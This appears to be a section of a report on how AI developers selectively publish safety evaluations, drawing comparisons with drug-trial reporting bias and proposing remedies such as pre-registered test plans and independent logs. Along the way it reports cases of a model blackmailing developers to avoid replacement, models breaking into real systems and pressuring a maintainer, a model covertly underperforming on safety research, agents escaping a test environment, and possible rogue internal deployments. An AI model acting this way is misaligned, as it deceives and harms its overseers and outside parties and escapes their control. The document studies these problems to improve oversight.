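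In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published at release and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on how fully each covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' coverage was sparse and had declined over time for bias and environmental impact, while outside researchers tested bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows what a model cost to train or how it treated the workers who filtered the data. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

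Choosing which tests to publish by subject is different from choosing by result. A company that never publishes bias tests leaves out the good results along with the bad, and it may not run the tests at all. The effect on readers can be similar, since they learn more about a model's strengths than its faults. But fixing the problem would mean making companies test and report on the neglected subjects, whereas a company that hides only its bad results has already run the tests and would only need to publish the rest.

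These studies count only public disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to disclose privately, so a developer might be telling governments more even as it publishes less.

### Missing details in tests for dangerous abilities

Some companies publish detailed reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using STREAM, a checklist of what an expert would need to know to judge a test of this kind of risk. McCaslin had helped to write the checklist. Two analysts usually assessed each test independently, settled their differences with the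 third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that applied. They met far fewer for individual tests, and Google met at most five of 19 for any one test. The researchers had chosen reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most others were probably less detailed. All three companies wrote their reports before the checklist existed.

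One of the seven unmet criteria corresponds to naming a primary outcome in advance. To meet it, the company must state what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it decided this before testing. Otherwise, the company can see the score first and then decide that it is reassuring.

Two examples from the comparison show how accurate numbers can leave the wrong impression. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test, which favours the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested that the new model was no more dangerous. When SecureBio, the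 organisation that built the test, ran a harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio published the recommended version, so its choice of version is not evidence of bad faith.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes the same three companies' reports more broadly. In three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices meaningfully, but did not explain why those scores didn't show that they already could. In reporting on an earlier model, Anthropic had said it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. It used the benchmark again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning, and reported that the models were below the threshold. An auditor of a drug trial would want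 to know why an outcome's status had changed in this way.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies' test conditions make models look weaker than they are. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of whether a model can do AI research, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 15 percent of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73 percent of the time. Both of Google DeepMind's scores are accurate, but the second is closer to what a determined user could achieve. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic analysis. They show that test conditions can decide the result, but not how often companies have chosen conditions for that reason.

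### A late card and a missing one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish a report on each major release more powerful than existing models, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

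Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. It first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, without naming them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked the model. It had told Time magazine that it gave the institute the model only after the release.

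The delay does not seem to have hidden an alarming result, since Google concluded in its reports that the model lacked dangerous biological and chemical abilities. Critics blamed the race to release models before competitors, which is the simpler explanation. Either way, people who began using the model in March did so without the safety results.

OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after the release, and it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI could defend that decision because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But when developers decide which models need a report, readers can't assume from a missing card that a model was harmless or untested.

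### Models that stay inside the company

System cards usually accompany releases, so a model that a company only uses internally may never get one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open for more than 150 years.

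The same sources said internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or impossible to control, and that some models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. The public learned of these results from anonymous employees. Mills doesn't describe the tests' design or report their scores, so readers can't judge how serious the findings are. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

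Publishing model cards only for released models can bias the public record even if every employee is honest. If a company holds back a model because it did badly on safety tests, the worst results will be missing from the cards. The 2007 American law on trial results had the same flaw, since it left out drugs that never won approval. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models they have held back for this reason, rather than because of cost or because a better version was ready.

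### Limits on publishing research

Developers also run studies that would normally appear as research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the new rules included a six-month wait before publishing generative AI papers that the company considers "strategic", and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published.

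An embargo on valuable ideas is ordinary commercial secrecy, and it affects successful work most. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises the report as also saying that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. If so, this is selective publication in the same sense as in drug trials. But the researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company trying only to look better than its rival would have wanted to publish. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid controversy. The accounts come from a few scientists and don't show how many papers DeepMind held back or how many unflattering ones it allowed researchers to publish.

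The restrictions may have led some staff to leave Google. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the research firm Zeki showing that the number of researchers and engineers DeepMind hired for each one who left fell from roughly 12 to about two, and that the drop coincided with the tighter rules. Other laboratories were recruiting hard at the time, so the timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the drop.

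OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its research on the economy. Wired reported in December 2025, citing people close to the matter, that the company had become hesitant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that a member of its economic research team had left over the team's direction. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Unlike the court filing on Meta's Project Mercury, these accounts don't identify a particular finding that outsiders could examine.

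### Bad news that developers published

Developers also publish results that make their products look bad. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that the model might have dangerous biological abilities. The model's system card described a test in which it blackmailed developers who were trying to replace it. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post complained that the card gave the episode only a few lines. Anthropic later published a longer study of such behaviour.

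*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that the test environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

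A second assessment, from October, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

These reports are evidence against the idea that developers publish only flattering results. They are weaker evidence of what a company does with results that only it knows about, because outsiders were involved in every case. The owners of the affected systems might have discovered the break-ins, and the British institute published its own account of its test. Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent and could have lost a good deal if someone else had disclosed the results first.

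OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 is more telling because the company held the evidence itself and could have kept it private. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when it was framed as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

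Publishing bad news can also benefit a developer. Readers who see a company admit serious faults may trust its favourable results more, and a warning about a model's dangerous abilities also implies that the model is powerful. This doesn't make the findings less true, but it means a few candid reports can't show that a company publishes bad results as readily as good ones.

### Incomplete reporting and selective reporting

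To find out whether developers choose which tests to publish based on the results, researchers need to know every test a developer ran and how the unpublished ones turned out. Suppose two developers each run 100 safety tests and publish 30 of them in a model card. The first has ten alarming results and chooses which tests to publish without regard to how they came out, and three of the published results are alarming. The second has 30 alarming results and publishes three of those and 27 reassuring ones. A reader who compared the cards would think the two models equally safe, although the second had three times as many alarming results.

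Checklists like STREAM and indexes of disclosure would not distinguish the two developers either, because they measure how well a company describes the tests it reports. These studies have documented incomplete reporting of AI tests well, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the missing results were worse than the published ones. Evidence that publication depended on results comes from the private variants on Chatbot Arena, whose scores Meta did not have to publish, and from the anonymous accounts of DeepMind's papers.

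Researchers studying drug trials began to make progress when they could compare articles with plans written beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in its collection. The field is new and developers had no reason to fill it in, so this doesn't prove that they never write plans. But an auditor checking AI tests for switched outcomes would find no plans there to compare with the published results.

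## What the evidence implies for unpublished AI evaluations

Researchers could trace the bias in drug trials because people outside the sponsors' control kept records, but AI developers hold nearly all the records of their own tests.

### Who holds the equivalent records

Each method used on drug trials depends on a particular record, and most of these records have some counterpart in AI.

| Method | Record it needs | Nearest AI equivalent | Who holds it |
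|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing regulators' files with articles | FDA reviews | Reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office | The developer and the office |
| Auditing planned outcomes | Protocol or early registry entry | Internal test plans, if staff write them | The developer |
| Following up completed trials | Trial registry | Computer logs of test runs | The developer |
| Screening for invented data | Patients' records | Transcripts of the model's answers | The developer, and sometimes an evaluator |
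| Comparing sponsors | Trials of the same drug with other funding | Outsiders' tests of released models | Anyone |
| Surveying scientists | Anonymous answers | Anonymous answers from evaluation staff | Nobody, until someone runs the survey |

Outsiders could use the last two methods now. They already retest released models, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's o3. But they usually test the public version, whose safeguards may block the answers needed to test for dangerous abilities. They also can't test a model that stays inside the company.

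Researchers could survey evaluation staff about how often they had rerun a test and reported only one score. The coin-toss method from the Dutch misconduct survey would protect people who admitted it. The answers would be as hard to interpret as those the scientists gave in the Dutch survey, but even a rough estimate would be useful because no other method covers tests that left no public trace.

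A complete record would in one respect be easier to keep for AI tests than in medicine, because the computers that run the tests can automatically save every prompt, setting and answer. However, no one other than the developer has a copy.

### What the law requires developers to hand over

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator's file. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the European market, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on how it tested the model for severe risks, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show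 the office only reassuring answers. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive details.

The FDA received reports on every vilazodone trial. The European code requires a detailed account of the evaluations behind a company's risk assessment, but not a list of every attempt. So even if the AI Office opened its files, researchers could not be sure how many evaluations the company had run.

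California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. These summaries, which the public doesn't see, partly cover the unreleased models that system cards leave out. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing an invented score would clearly break that rule, and publishing only the lowest of ten scores might.

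New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger rule on records. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

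The US federal government's review of AI systems is voluntary. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, it can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, according to Newsday (2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials can use confidential records to protect the public, as the FDA did when it rejected ziprasidone in 1998, but outside researchers can't use those records to measure bias.

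### Evaluators who enter by agreement

Some outsiders see internal evaluations by arrangement with the developer. The best documented is METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control. METR did its early projects on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should describe it as having audited those models.

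METR obtained better terms for a pilot assessment in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. A company with the right to approve the report might well have blocked that conclusion.

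The agreements still left room for selection. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left, so readers could not tell from the report whether four companies had started or six. Companies could also redact confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stood by its conclusions. METR told readers more about its constraints than most evaluators do.

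*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the company chose the auditors and who paid them. The next lowest, 0.35, was for the auditors' access and resources. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on integrity. The scores measure only what the reports disclose, so they are not evidence that anyone influenced the results, but a reader of those reports could not have ruled it out.

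The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement with their developers. It has published at least one result that embarrassed a developer, an account of how Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

Companies have also promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports. None of the layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026)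 reports that the six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but that no date is set for finishing the audits.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could audit controls it helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that customers would mistake a clean report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. An auditor who checks only whether monitoring works would have no reason to ask how many times the developer ran a test before choosing which score to publish.

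### The dismissals at OpenAI

When outsiders get access through an agreement with a company, the company decides what its staff may tell them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such decisions.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity. It adds that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions, apart from any the report points out.

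Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussing *Brief independent investigation* complained that the researchers had to keep to a list of seven questions and could not query the main model involved. One added that METR's invitation to the next investigation would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Others noted that OpenAI had planned for only two days and twice invited the researchers back when the data was insufficient.

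About five weeks after that report appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the investigators' technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's account. Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the reason given was access to an executive's email, which Wang had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a joint letter in which the three said the dismissals had discouraged colleagues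 from speaking openly.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three AI safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and the company said it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

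Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to punish staff who pass on confidential information, and OpenAI's phrase "went beyond" implies that contact with the evaluators was at least part of its complaint. But neither side has published the messages or the detailed findings of the investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or did what their jobs required.

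Whoever is right, an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators won't know what they missed. Written terms listing what staff can share would protect both the company's secrets and the people answering questions. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but its list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

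### Ten configurations and one published score

Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone troubleshoot a dangerous laboratory procedure. It runs the test in ten configurations that differ in prompt wording, available tools and number of attempts. The scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points.

As in the earlier calculation, the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 7.7 points. A company that published its highest score would report about 57.7, and one that published its lowest would report about 42.3. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models in the same way and publish scores 15 points apart without altering any scores. If their safety policies required extra safeguards at 55, only the company that published its highest score would appear to need them.

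The average score across prompts is a better guide to a typical user's experience than the highest or lowest score. For a dangerous ability, the highest score matters most, because a person who wants help with a weapon can try many prompts and keep the one that works. Publishing only the average would hide part of the danger, and publishing only the lowest score would hide most of it.

But the highest score may be partly due to luck. Suppose that real differences between the configurations have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that chance adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Together they give the observed standard deviation of 5, since 16 + 9 = 25. On average, 16/25 of the top configuration's 7.7-point lead is then real, so it would score about 54.9 in a repeat test. The company could fairly argue that this is just below its threshold, but the argument would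 be credible only if it published both the repeat test and the original ten scores.

A reader could estimate the highest score by adding 15.4 to 42.3, but only if they knew that 42.3 was the lowest of ten scores and how widely the scores varied. The number of attempts is therefore one of the most useful things a system card could include, and publishing it would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

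### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

AI tests often have no equivalent of a clinical trial's primary outcome, because a developer runs dozens of tests for different abilities and learns as it goes. Staff may discover that a tool was broken or that the model misinterpreted the instructions, and a corrected test is better than the planned one. An audit that counted every departure from the plan would therefore mix many repairs with a few self-serving changes. The comparison with clinical trials works better for tests tied to a threshold in the developer's safety policy, because the company has a decision to make and can state beforehand what score would change it.

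A drug is the same compound throughout its trials, but an AI developer may keep training a model after testing it and release the later version. An unpublished bad result may therefore describe a fault that the company has since fixed. Omitting that result could be harmless if the company ran the same test on the released version, but readers would need to know which version each score came from.

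Some material is dangerous to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian innovation ministry's website by members of an international network of AI institutes, recommends transparency by default. The exceptions are questions that contain weapons information, techniques for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. The post suggests giving the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers different levels of detail. Drug companies rarely have such a good reason for secrecy, but it justifies withholding a test's contents much more than its score. A developer that withholds both could still show them to a government institute, which could confirm that the published summary was fair.

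Compulsory disclosure might also lead developers to test less. METR has acknowledged that a duty to report risks could discourage companies from looking for them, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory when its results became inconvenient, and an AI developer could drop a test more easily. A drug company can't avoid disclosure by skipping trials, because the FDA won't approve the drug without them. The risk of less testing is a reason to require certain tests along with disclosure. It is a weaker reason for secrecy, since developers also need accurate results to improve their products and avoid disasters.

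The last difference is what counts as a favourable result. A drug maker nearly always wants a larger benefit, while an AI developer may want high scores on ability tests and low scores on danger tests. If developers chose which scores to publish on that basis, the errors could cancel in an overall average even though both sets of scores were misleading. Researchers looking for a funding effect in AI would have to analyse the two kinds of test separately and decide in advance which direction counted as favourable for each.

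### What a reader can infer from silence

The developer may not have run the test, or may have left the result out for an innocent reason, so a missing result is not proof of a bad one. The more common these explanations are, the less a reader can infer from the omission.

A missing result is stronger evidence of a problem when developers routinely publish reassuring results. Suppose that 30 percent of models would do alarmingly badly on some safety test, and that developers always hide those results. If they also leave out 90 percent of the reassuring results because nobody had time to write them up, a missing result raises the probability of an alarming one only from 30 to 32 percent. If they leave out 40 percent of the reassuring results, the probability rises to 52 percent, and if they leave out only 5 percent, it rises to 90 percent.

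A missing test result is most suspicious when the developer published results from the same test for its previous model, or had promised to publish them, and doesn't explain the omission. Even then, the benchmark may have become too easy. Readers can infer very little from the absence of a test that developers seldom report.

Silence from an outside evaluator is even less informative. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that when METR works on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is working with, and they refer to the project by a codename. METR may have published nothing about a model because it never tested it, is still testing it, or doesn't have permission to report what it found.

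### Remedies and the objections to them

An advance test plan would make it harder for a developer to choose the test conditions after seeing the scores. For each test that could affect a release or a safeguard, the developer would write down the model version, the configurations and the score that would change its decision, and deposit the plan with an outsider before starting. If the plan were dangerous to publish, the developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the document that reveals practically nothing about its contents but changes if anyone edits a word. An auditor who later received the plan could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the plan.

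Developers could change the plan for an AI test if they declared the change, as in medicine, and could run exploratory tests without a plan if they labeled them as exploratory. This should ease any concern that plans would slow them down or lock them into bad tests. Vague and edited registry entries have weakened audits of medical studies, so a plan would have to name the settings as well as the benchmark, and whoever held it would have to keep every version.

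Outsiders can't learn from plans about tests that a developer never planned openly, so they also need a complete log. Each time a developer finished a run of a designated safety test, its software would send the model version, settings and score to an outside body. The body could keep the log private but still confirm, for example, that a score on a system card was the third highest of ten, and let approved researchers compare the published results with the rest. Of the remedies discussed here, this one addresses withheld trials, the largest measured cause of the funding effect among psychiatric drugs, which probably account for about half of that effect.

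METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is a partial precedent, because it includes incidents of misbehaving AI agents that companies had reported to METR privately. But companies chose which incidents to report, and a log would be of little use if they could also choose which tests to include. A developer could run a test without logging it, just as some trials were never registered. Auditors could look for such tests in the company's computing records, and employees could report them. A log of dangerous results would also attract thieves, so its holder would need strong security. Smaller companies might struggle with the cost, which is a reason to require logs only for the most capable models.

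The body that holds the log should be independent of the developers, which rules out an auditor who reports only to the company's board. METR would be in a difficult position too, because although donations fund it, companies supply its access to models and much of the computing it uses. The AI Office or a national institute would be more independent, though a government might keep inconvenient findings secret. Whoever holds the log, the law would need penalties that companies expect to be enforced, unlike the American fines for unreported drug trials.

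Evaluators also need a right to publish. A contract could let them publish after a short notice period and limit redactions to dangerous or truly proprietary details. METR's pilot came close, since companies got a draft a week before publication but could not block it. The main addition should be a rule that the evaluator will name any company that withdraws, because otherwise a company that expects bad news can leave unnoticed.

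The strongest objection to such terms is that a company might refuse to admit evaluators at all. METR offered the silent exit because it needed companies to take part, and it probably learned more that way than it would have by insisting on stricter terms. An evaluator that relies on invitations can't solve this problem alone. Companies could no longer refuse if the law required access, as it does for FDA inspectors. One LessWrong commenter proposed giving investigators the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

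Companies may not fix a problem even after an evaluation reporting it is published. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the figure may overstate how many went unfixed. Evaluators would need the right to repeat their tests to find out which problems remain.
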